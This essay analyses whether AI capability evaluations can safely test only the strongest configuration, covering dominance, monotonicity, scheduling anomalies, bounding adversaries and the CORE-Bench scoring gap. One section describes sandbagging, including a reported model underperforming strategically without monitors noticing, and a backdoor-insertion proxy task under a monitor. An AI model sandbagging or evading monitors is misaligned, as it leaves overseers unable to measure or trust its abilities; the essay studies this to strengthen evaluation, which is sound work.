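# Testing Only the Strongest Configuration of an AI Model: The Dominance and Monotonicity Assumptions

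## Configurations and what it means for one to dominate another

Before releasing a powerful AI model, its developer usually runs dangerous capability tests, and outside evaluators often do too. These tests measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computers. The scores depend not only on the model but also on the software around it, the tools it can use, the time and computing power it gets, and the filters between it and the user. These choices allow far more combinations than anyone can test, so many evaluators test only the combination they think is strongest and treat its score as a ceiling for all the others.

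Testing only the strongest configuration rests on two assumptions. The dominance assumption is that the chosen configuration does at least as well as every other one on every task that matters. The monotonicity assumption is that adding more of a resource, such as computing time or tools, never lowers performance. Monotonicity is the usual reason for believing in dominance. Some critics object that even the best score anyone has obtained is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Others would rather test the configurations that people will actually use.

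### What the test results decide

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the common kinds of test. A developer may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model it already judged safe enough to release. It may test one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck for an attacker, such as laboratory technique for biological weapons. Or it may have volunteers work through a harmless imitation of a whole attack, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference in their performance.

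Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are descriptions, written in advance, of abilities that would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Most company policies work this way, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

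In the summer of 2026, a set of these tests delayed one of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that early tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, further tests had shown that Astra met the threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated the model Critical, reported that it had delayed parts of its development and release, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

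A finding that a model falls short of a threshold matters just as much. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. The claim that the model could not replace these experts covers any user with any equipment, but the evaluators tried only some of the possibilities.

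### The parts of a configuration

A *configuration* is a model together with its scaffold, tools, compute budget, settings and safeguards. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A score for one may not hold for the other, and Anthropic notes which one it used for each test. Similarly, OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from a version with special access for security work, which most users do not get.

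In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) divide the description of a tested system into two parts. The first identifies the model by its architecture, version and any fine-tuning. The second, which they call the operational context, covers the means of access, settings, tools, compute limit and hardware. Two evaluators can test the same model and still get different scores because their operational contexts differ.

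The *scaffold*, which many developers call a harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent. A language model on its own produces only text. In the simplest scaffold, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. More elaborate scaffolds add a planning step, a memory, or calls to other models. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, success rates differed between scaffolds by at most 8 percentage points, but the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. An agent would therefore reach a spending cap much sooner in one scaffold than in another.

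*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several techniques, such as generating many answers and keeping the best. AISI cites research estimating that the gains can be comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best performance obtainable from the same model. Refusals can widen this gap, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Evaluators therefore often test a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to comply with requests and not trained to refuse harmful ones.

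*Capability* means what a model can do when well elicited. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, is evidence of capability. *Propensity* means what a model tends to do in given conditions. OpenAI measured it by giving models very hard hacking tasks with tempting off-limits targets nearby. With production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests, and the more capable Astra did so in none. Evaluators need both measurements, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), because capability affects whether a harm is possible and propensity affects how likely it is. The definitions of dominance below are about capability, where a higher score has a clear meaning.

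### Why nobody can test every configuration

Suppose an evaluator can choose among four scaffolds, five levels of *reasoning effort* (a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts) and three compute budgets, and can switch each of ten tools on or off. The tools can be combined in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so there are 4 × 5 × 3 × 1,024 = 61,440 configurations. Testing every configuration of one version of one model on 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, takes 18,432,000 runs. At ten minutes a run, that is about 350 years of agent time.

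In practice, there are more configurations to choose from than this. *Harness Engineering* (2026) studies the source code of eleven systems, all of them coding agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists one safety test suite with 75 tools and another with 104, and 75 tools already have more than 10^22 subsets. The count above also leaves out prompts, safeguards and the machine on which the agent works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the machine set-up alone could shift coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models.

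Most of the 61,440 configurations come from the tool subsets, so an assumption about tools rules out the most. If extra tools never hurt, the full set of ten can stand in for all 1,024 subsets, and 60 configurations remain. If a larger budget never hurts either, 20 remain, and if more reasoning effort never hurts, four remain. Those four differ only in their scaffold. Scaffolds have no natural scale from less to more, so monotonicity does not apply, and the evaluator has to judge separately that one scaffold beats the other three everywhere. If that also holds, 300 runs replace 18.4 million.

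### Dominance, monotonicity and the upper envelope

Let s(c,t) be the score of configuration c on task t, for instance the probability that c succeeds at t in one attempt. Let C be the set of all configurations of a model that someone could use, and let T be the set of tasks that matter for the danger in question.

Configuration c *dominates* configuration d if s(c,t) ≥ s(d,t) for every task t in T. A higher average is not enough, because d could still score higher on some tasks. But c dominates d exactly when c has at least as high an average as d under every weighting of the tasks. If c scores at least as high on each task, its average is at least as high under any weighting. Conversely, if c's average is at least as high under every weighting, that includes putting all the weight on any single task, so c scores at least as high on each task. If two configurations each score higher than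 the other on some tasks, neither dominates, and a large set of configurations may contain none that dominates all the others.

Performance is *monotone* in a resource if adding more of it, with no other change, never lowers s(c,t) on any task in T. For tools, "more" means a set that includes all the old ones. The assumption rests on the hope that an agent can leave an extra tool or hour unused without doing worse, which economists call *free disposal*.

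The *presumed strongest configuration* is the single configuration that an evaluator tests, assuming that it dominates every other configuration in C. An evaluator who tests several configurations can compute the *tested maximum*, M(t), which is the best score on task t among the configurations tested. The *upper envelope*, U(t), is the best score on task t among all configurations in C, tested or not.

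M(t) can never exceed U(t), because every tested configuration belongs to C and the maximum over all of C is at least the maximum over any part of it. This holds for exact scores, but with only a few attempts per task, a lucky run can push a measured score above the true U(t). The elicitation gap on task t is U(t) − M(t). If an evaluator tests one configuration, the gap is zero on every task exactly when that configuration dominates all of C.

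The envelope depends on who counts as a possible user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers estimating a model's upper limit to start from a specific threat, such as a thief who has the weights but little computing power for fine-tuning, rather than an adversary with unlimited resources. Narrowing C can lower the envelope but cannot raise it, so part of the argument over ceilings is about which attackers to plan for.

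### Three configurations, none of them dominant

This example has one model in three configurations and two equally common types of task. Type A might be short jobs that a few commands can finish, and type B long jobs that need planning and special tools. The numbers are invented.

| Configuration | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Planner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
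| Planner with 40 tools | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Best configuration for each type | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose the developer has promised new safeguards for any model that averages 0.55 or more. An evaluator who presumes the planner with 40 tools is strongest tests only that configuration, gets 0.5, and reports that the model is below the threshold. Testing all three configurations and reporting the best average gives the same result. But a user who takes the plain shell for type A tasks and the 40-tool planner for type B tasks averages 0.6, which is above the threshold. The evaluator who tested all three could have found this in the same data by picking the best configuration for each task before averaging. This method can never give a lower number than the best average of a single configuration.

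No configuration in the table dominates another, and performance is not monotone in tools, since the 40 extra tools lower the planner's score on type A by 0.1. Which configuration looks strongest depends on the mix of tasks. The plain shell scores highest when type A makes up more than three quarters of the work, the bare planner when it makes up between half and three quarters, and the 40-tool planner when it makes up less than half. Testing only the two planners gives a maximum of 0.5 on type A and 0.6 on type B, which averages to 0.55, exactly on the line. Adding the plain shell raises that average to 0.6, even though the shell has the lowest average in the table.

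A user could also build a scaffold that identifies the type of each task and passes it to the better set-up. If it never misclassified a task, this scaffold would score 0.6 on both types and dominate the other three configurations. So C may contain a dominant configuration even though none of the obvious candidates is one, and the evaluator would have to build it.

Real measurements have shown a pattern like the one in the table. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 coding tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 in two scaffolds, Anthropic's own and a neutral one called deepagents. The model solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9.0 percentage points on the 61 tasks that involved a software repository, but led by 23.7 points on the 19 programming-contest tasks. These figures imply that the model would have solved about 55.6% of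 tasks with the better scaffold for each kind.

That figure is probably too generous. Arjmandi chose the split between repository and contest tasks after seeing the data and calls for a new experiment to test it. The lead of 23.7 points on 19 tasks also amounts to only four or five tasks. Results vary by chance as well. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a comparison of three scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks. Switching scaffolds changed whether an agent solved a task in about 13% of cases, and so did rerunning the same set-up.

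## The case for testing only the strongest configuration

### What testers commit to

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safety tests by purpose. *Maximal capability evaluations* measure the most a model can do without safeguards, *safeguard evaluations* measure how much harmful ability is still accessible with safeguards on, and *uplift studies* are the volunteer trials described earlier. Testing the strongest configuration is a maximal capability evaluation. The Forum advises running it when the model is at its most powerful, usually after the developer has trained it to follow instructions and before adding safeguards. Evaluators may use fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds to try to establish the model's "upper bound".

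The Forum also recommends repeating safeguard evaluations whenever a developer adds a tool or changes the safeguards. It does not recommend this for maximal capability evaluations, which is reasonable if the strongest configuration already had every tool that matters.

AISI likewise wants to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities", so that it doesn't underestimate what a skilled attacker could get out of them. Its researchers follow a checklist that has them run a pilot study, fix glaring failures in the agent's set-up, try every prompting technique that might help, and report what failed along with what worked.

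OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the most detail. It calls for tests that approximate the full capability an attacker in its threat model could extract. Evaluators use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If the company plans to release the weights, they should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. If the automated test results stay below levels set in advance, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI can then draw a conclusion about every configuration from a few tests of a single well-equipped one.

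That version of the framework dates from April 2025. It remains in use under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to full elicitation in seven of twelve company policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

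Both OpenAI documents caution that scaffolds keep improving, so the company treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Its version of the argument covers the scaffolds and attackers that exist at the time of testing, and OpenAI reassesses as they change.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning from one low score to the safety of every other configuration needs four premises:

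1. Configurations have an order of strength, with one configuration at the top.
2. Performance is monotone in that order.
3. The evaluator can build the top configuration and test it properly.
4. The threshold concerns capability, not propensity.

Let c\* be the top configuration and c any other. Since c is below c\* in the order, monotonicity gives s(c,t) ≤ s(c\*,t) on every task t, so c\* dominates c. If c\* falls below the threshold, so does c. A user also gains nothing by switching configurations between tasks, because c\* is already the best choice for each task.

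The conclusion weakens differently depending on which premise fails. If there is no single order because each of two scaffolds is better for some tasks, a low score is evidence only about the configurations that rank below the one tested. The evaluator can fix this with fairly few extra runs by testing the strongest configuration for each scaffold. In the earlier example of 61,440 configurations, testing all four scaffolds with everything else at its maximum would take 1,200 runs instead of 300.

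A failure of monotonicity is more serious, because a configuration with less of some input might exceed the threshold even if the tested one, which has the most of every input, does not. Unless the evaluator has some other reason to believe in dominance, a low score shows only that the tested configuration is below the threshold.

If the evaluator cannot build the strongest configuration, or the model hides its ability during the test, the evaluator can still conclude from a low score that any configuration the tested one dominates would also score low. Stronger configurations might score higher, including those that use scaffolds invented after the test.

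The last premise can fail when a developer cares about how a model behaves. Suppose the threshold were how often the model breaks into systems that the user has put off limits. No configuration would be better at breaking in than the strongest one, but a weaker one might try more often because it loses track of the restriction.

A high score takes far fewer assumptions to interpret than a low one. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI had experts direct the model at a hardened browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious code, and ran commands on the underlying computer. One configuration that can do this is enough to show that the model can, however the other configurations rank. The assumptions about order and monotonicity matter only when the evaluator wants to conclude that a model is not dangerous.

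### The free disposal lemma

The best argument for monotonicity is a short piece of mathematics. Consider an agent with a set of resources r, such as a command line and two hours of computing time. Let A(r) be the set of plans it could follow with those resources, and let v(a,t) be the chance that plan a succeeds on task t. The best the agent can do is

V(r,t) = the maximum of v(a,t) over all plans a in A(r).

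Now give the agent a larger set of resources R, which contains everything in r and something extra. Assume free disposal. Every plan in A(r) is then also in A(R), with the same chance of success as before. Let a\* be the best plan in A(r). Since a\* is in A(R) too, the maximum over A(R) is at least v(a\*,t), and so

V(R,t) ≥ v(a\*,t) = V(r,t).

An agent that always chooses its best plan cannot do worse with more resources. This can be proved for each task separately, so the larger set of resources dominates the smaller one.

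Real agents do not always choose the best plan, and ignoring an extra resource usually lowers their success somewhat. The lemma still holds approximately if both effects are small. Suppose that having to ignore the extra resource lowers the success of the old plans by at most k, and that the agent's actual plan with R falls short of its best plan by at most e. Its actual success with R is then at least V(R,t) − e, which is at least V(r,t) − k − e. Its actual success with r is at most V(r,t), so the extra resource lowers its success by at most k + e.

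In the invented table of the previous section, forty added tools lowered the planner's success on type A from 0.5 to 0.4, so k + e must be at least 0.1 there. The descriptions of forty tools take up part of the model's context window, which adds to k, and having forty tools gives the model more chances to pick a poor one, which adds to e. Experiments are needed to measure how large these losses are in practice.

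The lemma fits a skilled attacker better than it fits an agent. An attacker who notices that the extra tools are getting in the way can switch them off, so for that person more options are never worse. But the agent under test usually has to work with whatever the evaluator has switched on. Testing only the fully equipped agent may therefore deny it an option that a skilled attacker would have.

### Nine jobs that take longer with more processors

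In the 1960s the mathematician Ronald Graham studied a case where the lemma's conclusion fails even though the extra resource seems harmless. Several identical processors run a set of computing jobs, some of which must wait for others to finish. The jobs are in a fixed list. Whenever a processor is free, it scans the list from the top and starts the first job that is ready, without waiting for a better one.

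The standard example, from Graham (1969), in *Bounds on Multiprocessing Timing Anomalies*, has nine jobs. In list order they take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 units of time. Job 9 cannot start until job 1 is done, and jobs 5 to 8 cannot start until job 4 is done. This is what happens on three processors and on four, with start and finish times in brackets:

| Processor | With three processors | With four processors |
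|---|---|---|
| 1 | job 1 (0–3), job 9 (3–12) | job 1 (0–3), job 8 (3–7) |
| 2 | job 2 (0–2), job 4 (2–4), job 5 (4–8), job 7 (8–12) | job 2 (0–2), job 5 (2–6), job 9 (6–15) |
| 3 | job 3 (0–2), idle (2–4), job 6 (4–8), job 8 (8–12) | job 3 (0–2), job 6 (2–6) |
| 4 | – | job 4 (0–2), job 7 (2–6) |
| All jobs done at | 12 | 15 |

With three processors, jobs 1, 2 and 3 start at once, and job 4 waits until time 2. When processor 1 finishes job 1 at time 3, job 4 is still running, so jobs 5 to 8 are not ready. Processor 1 can start only job 9, the longest, which runs from 3 to 12. The other two processors finish the four medium jobs in the same period.

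The fourth processor lets job 4 start at time 0. Jobs 5 to 8 are then ready at time 2, and three of them start immediately. Processor 1 becomes free at time 3, but job 8 is ahead of job 9 in the list, so processor 1 takes job 8. Job 9 has to wait until time 6 and needs nine units, so everything ends at 15. From time 7 onwards, three of the four processors are idle.

An optimal scheduler would do no worse with the fourth processor. It could leave that processor idle and repeat the old schedule, which is the simplest form of free disposal. It could also use all four processors and move job 9 to the front of the list. Processor 1 would then start job 9 at time 3, and the work would again finish at time 12. No schedule can finish sooner on any number of processors, because jobs 1 and 9 must run one after the other and together take 3 + 9 = 12 units.

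Like adding processors, shortening jobs or removing limits on their order can delay the finish. With three processors, shortening each of the nine jobs by one unit moves the finish from 12 to 13. Letting jobs 5 and 6 start without waiting for job 4 moves it from 12 to 16.

Graham (1966) had already shown, in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, that moving from n processors to m can multiply the finishing time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/m, whatever the jobs and the list. For a move from three processors to four, the limit is 1.5, and the nine jobs take 1.25 times as long. Graham added that when the number of processors goes up, some new list always finishes no later than the old one. This is the lemma again, with the choice of list in place of the choice of plan.

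An agent's scaffold often contains rules like Graham's, such as telling the model to search the web before answering or to use up its remaining budget on checking. A rule that suits a small budget may suit a large one badly, so an evaluator who adds resources without revising the rules may record a lower score than before. AISI reports that current elicitation methods are often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", which is a reason to expect this problem. It follows from Graham's remark about lists that the evaluator should tune the scaffold again after adding a resource. Graham could bound the loss because he knew the rule exactly, but nobody knows the rule by which a language model picks its next step, so an evaluator has to measure the loss.

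### Standing in for the attacker

Premise 3 seems impossible to meet because it requires the strongest configuration anyone could build. Josh Clymer proposes a weaker requirement in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The evaluator uses a *bounding adversary*, a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person who might misuse the model. If a test team is at least as able as the attackers and cannot get the model to do something, the attackers probably cannot either.

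Clymer describes a capability evaluation in four steps. The evaluator first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a model inserts into a company's code. The evaluator then chooses a proxy task that resembles the real danger, such as coding problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor watches. Next, a test team gets the model to do this task as well as it can. Finally, the evaluator estimates from the results what could happen in real use. This estimate is supposed to be an upper bound on the risk measure for a particular model in a particular deployment.

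Whether the bound holds for human attackers depends on how their labour and skill compare with the testers'. Clymer gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably has more people than all the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each member is probably more skilled. It cannot match everyone who works on open-source AI, but when they publish a better scaffold, the team can read about it as easily as a terrorist can, so it stays ahead of the terrorist.

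Clymer rightly compares the test team with the combined pool of attackers, because many weaker attackers can together have a better chance than the team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team has a 50% chance of finding a configuration that passes the threshold, and that each of 300 independent attackers has a 1% chance. The team is fifty times as likely to succeed as any one attacker, but the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A range of skills on the team also helps, because a team that is better overall can still miss a trick that one attacker knows.

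The method works only while the developer controls the model. As long as the weights stay on its own servers, the developer can repeat the tests when better scaffolds appear and restrict access if the scores jump. Once the weights are public, no one can recall them, and attackers can keep improving the model for years. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community".

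The model itself may also underperform. It may have a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, or it may imitate how a person would do the job when its own way would work better. It may also *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose. Training a helpful-only version removes weaknesses that show up across many tasks, but a model that sandbags only on a few crucial tests may never do so during that training. The evaluator can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, but this can miss sandbagging too. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AIs, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the training won't correct it.

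When Clymer wrote, models seemed barely able to sandbag in such a targeted way, but that has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform strategically without the monitors noticing. Astra did this under instruction, so the result does not show that it held back in its own capability tests, but evaluators can no longer dismiss the possibility on the grounds that the model is incapable of it. If a model can and does sandbag, OpenAI's framework calls for either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate based on the results in which the model was not holding back.

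### Cost, speed and errors on the safe side

An evaluator who doubts some of the premises may still have practical reasons to concentrate on one configuration. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated tests run fairly quickly but often give an incomplete picture, while expert red teaming (a structured attempt by specialists to bring out harmful abilities) and uplift studies take longer and probe more deeply. A developer might manage one laboratory study with volunteers before a release, but not twenty, so it has to decide which configuration the volunteers get, and the strongest is the natural choice.

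Automated tests face a similar trade-off. With a budget of 6,000 runs and a set of 100 tasks, an evaluator can test twenty configurations with three attempts at each task, or one configuration with sixty. If the model fails all three attempts at a dangerous task, a true success rate as high as 63% is still compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level. If it fails all sixty, the figure is 5%. The difference matters because a patient attacker can try a hundred times. AISI's optstop tool helps by continuing to run tests where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimates are already precise or stable enough. However, the sixty attempts give a more precise estimate for only one configuration.

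Speed matters because developers release models often. OpenAI says that because its releases are frequent, it relies on automated tests that it can run on every model. It uses slower, deeper studies to check that those tests still measure the right thing. Testing one configuration is faster than testing several, and easier to repeat in the same form on the next model.

Most users will never have the best scaffold, the largest budget and a model that does not refuse, so a test with all three will usually overstate what they can do. For severe harms, overstating this is better than understating it. A developer can add further caution by leaving a margin. If the alarm level is set a distance d below the real threshold, a score below the alarm level still means that every configuration is below the real threshold, as long as the average elicitation gap is no more than d. In the earlier example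 of three configurations, a margin of 0.1 would have covered what a user gains by switching between set-ups, and it would have triggered the alarm. OpenAI applies margins of this kind, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. Testing the strongest configuration errs on the safe side only when that configuration is at least as strong as the ones people use. If a leaner configuration does better on the dangerous task, testing only the richest one understates the risk, and the evaluator has no score that would reveal the error.

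## The case that a tested maximum is only a lower bound

An evaluator may be right that one configuration dominates all the others and still not have tested it. People who treat a tested maximum as a lower bound can accept most of the argument for testing only the strongest configuration, including the order of strength and monotonicity. But they reject the premise that the evaluator can build that configuration. In their view, someone may beat the best score so far, M(t), next month with the same model.

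### What a failed attempt proves

One success, such as Astra's browser escape, shows that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot would require every configuration in C to fail. An evaluator who has seen forty configurations fail knows only about those forty.

A failed search is still evidence that no configuration passes the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before testing an evaluator sees a 50% chance that some configuration passes. If the test team would miss such a configuration one time in five, a failed search lowers that chance to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the team would miss it four times in five, the chance falls only to 44%. The strength of a negative result therefore depends on the team's miss rate, which evaluators can't determine from the failed runs alone.

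Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early statement of the pessimistic view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model. Their main example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of its buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The elicitation gap in the first result was therefore at least 66 percentage points.

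They add that a model can pick up skills from the material it works with during a task. A model that narrowly fails each step of an attack when the steps are tested separately might learn the missing skills while attempting the whole attack, so those failures would not show that it cannot carry out the attack.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception. Evaluators could in principle assess the risk of human misuse if they were better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, for instance because only the evaluators could fine-tune the model. This condition is close to Clymer's bounding adversary, and it also fails once attackers get the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of the condition. They see no such exception for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found, or might have underperformed on purpose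 during the test.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) credit three testing organisations, Apollo Research, METR and AISI, with identifying this problem. Apollo observed that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. METR found that on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

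As mentioned earlier, OpenAI cautioned in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that a one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI (2026) repeated the sentence almost unchanged in its Frontier Governance Framework, released on 28 May.

The newer framework puts the sentence in a passage on deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In that passage, OpenAI also holds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a lower bound alone cannot do this. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint about the 2025 version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, writing that tests do give a lower bound but "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". OpenAI's main way of getting from a lower bound to an upper bound is a safety margin.

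### How CORE-Bench fell in a week

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research in computer science, social science and medicine. In its hardest version, the agent gets only a paper's code repository and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that compares agents on nine benchmarks, had built a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent so that it could compare models fairly on the test. In late November 2025 the project published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model.

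Within days Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, told the team that the same model did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The team spent three days checking this. Kapoor (2025) announced the result on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

The score rose in two steps. The new scaffold took it from 42% to 78%, with the grading unchanged. The percentages correspond to 19 and 35 of 45 tasks, so the scaffold was worth 16 tasks. Corrected grading then took the score from 78% to 95%. The original graders had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. Where all three runs gave identical numbers, the range had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some other questions had more than one valid reading. The team checked the model's answers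 by hand on eight affected tasks and accepted them all, and it dropped a ninth task because the paper's dataset had vanished from the web. That left 42 successes in 44 tasks. (Since 35 + 8 is 43, one of the nine tasks must already have counted as a success.)

Kapoor gives no corrected score for the old scaffold, so nobody can divide the rise exactly between the better scaffold and the corrected grading. But if the grading errors were confined to those nine tasks, CORE-Agent would have solved at most 27 of the remaining 44, or 61%, and the better scaffold would still account for at least 34 percentage points. Each score comes from a single run, but a difference of 16 tasks in 45 is too large to attribute to chance. The better set-up was also cheaper. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists the Claude Code run at $87 and the two runs of Opus 4.5 that scored 42% at $153 and $169.

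The grading errors were separate from the elicitation gap. They made the measured score of one configuration too low, and would have done so even if that configuration had been the strongest possible. They also grew with the model's ability. The best agents scored about 20% when the team built the benchmark, and the flaws became apparent only when an agent started solving tasks by valid methods the graders had not expected. An evaluator watching for a threshold near the top of a test's scale should therefore read the remaining failures by hand.

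This case is strong evidence that a competent team can publish a score less than half as high as it should be, but only weak evidence that a determined search would fail to find a model's limit. The Princeton team used a uniform scaffold to allow comparison and was not searching for the limit. A safety team that followed OpenAI's rule to use the best available scaffolds would probably have tried Claude Code at once, since it was public and came from the model's own developer. Golev's comparison of three scaffolds, described earlier, found differences of at most 8 points.

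Opus 4.5's score of 42% with CORE-Agent was already a warning sign, because the older Opus 4.1 had scored 51%. When a new model does worse than its predecessor on work its developer trained it to do, there is reason to suspect the scaffold. Kapoor was unsure of the cause but guessed that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

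### What published scores leave out

Readers can judge how far a published score might fall short of the model's true maximum only if they know which configuration produced it. Gringras and Salahshoor checked how often academic papers report the configuration. They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models on applied tasks such as medicine, law and coding. They used a language model to read the abstracts and narrowed 112,303 candidates to 18,574. They also extracted details from the full text of 4,766.

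Of the 3,052 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could work out which settings applied, only 36 (1.2%) reported all of them. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% disclosed in the full text whether it was on. Only 18% gave the date of the test. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI or language models in general, although the evidence concerned particular models in particular set-ups.

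Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models trailed the best ones. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the index of the best model tested from the highest index available at the time of the test. The median gap over 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

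The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. With an assumed delay of a year, the median gap is 3.8 points, and with no delay it is 14.8. The median gap was 3.5 points in the 746 papers that stated their test date and tested a model with an index score.

This gap is between different models, whereas the elicitation gap defined earlier is between configurations of the same model. Gringras and Salahshoor are clear that the audit cannot show whether a newer model would change any paper's conclusion. To sketch how configuration and model age could combine, they start from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and apply nine downgrades in turn, such as weaker reasoning and no tools, to reach 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps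 rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model, so the sketch gives little idea of the true size of the effect. The disclosure figures are more useful, because they show that a reader who sees "AI cannot do X" in an abstract usually cannot find out what was tried.

### How long a margin lasts

An evaluator can account for the capability a test misses by setting the alarm level a margin d below the real threshold, as described earlier. But a fixed margin can become too small, because the elicitation gap grows after the test as people build better scaffolds for the same model.

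Let θ be the threshold for an average score, and let the tested maximum be below θ − d. Suppose that the elicitation gap at the time of the test is at most g, and that new techniques widen it by at most r a month. After τ months, the best score anyone can get from the model is below θ − d + g + rτ. It stays below the threshold as long as g + rτ ≤ d, that is, for

τ ≤ (d − g) / r.

With a margin of 20 points, a gap (g) of 5 points and growth (r) of 2.5 points a month, the bound holds for six months. If the evaluator tests again within that time using the newest techniques and the score still passes, the period restarts. This is a real upper bound, but it is temporary and only as reliable as the estimates of g and r.

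CORE-Bench shows what happens when g is wrong. The gap was at least 36 points on the day the score appeared, so a 20-point margin would have been too small from the start. A 36-point margin would have covered the scaffold change, but it would have lowered the alarm level for a 60% threshold to 24%. Of the 49 entries on the Princeton leaderboard, 29 score at least 24%, and only two reach 60%. A developer who used such a margin everywhere would put heavy safeguards on many models that didn't need them.

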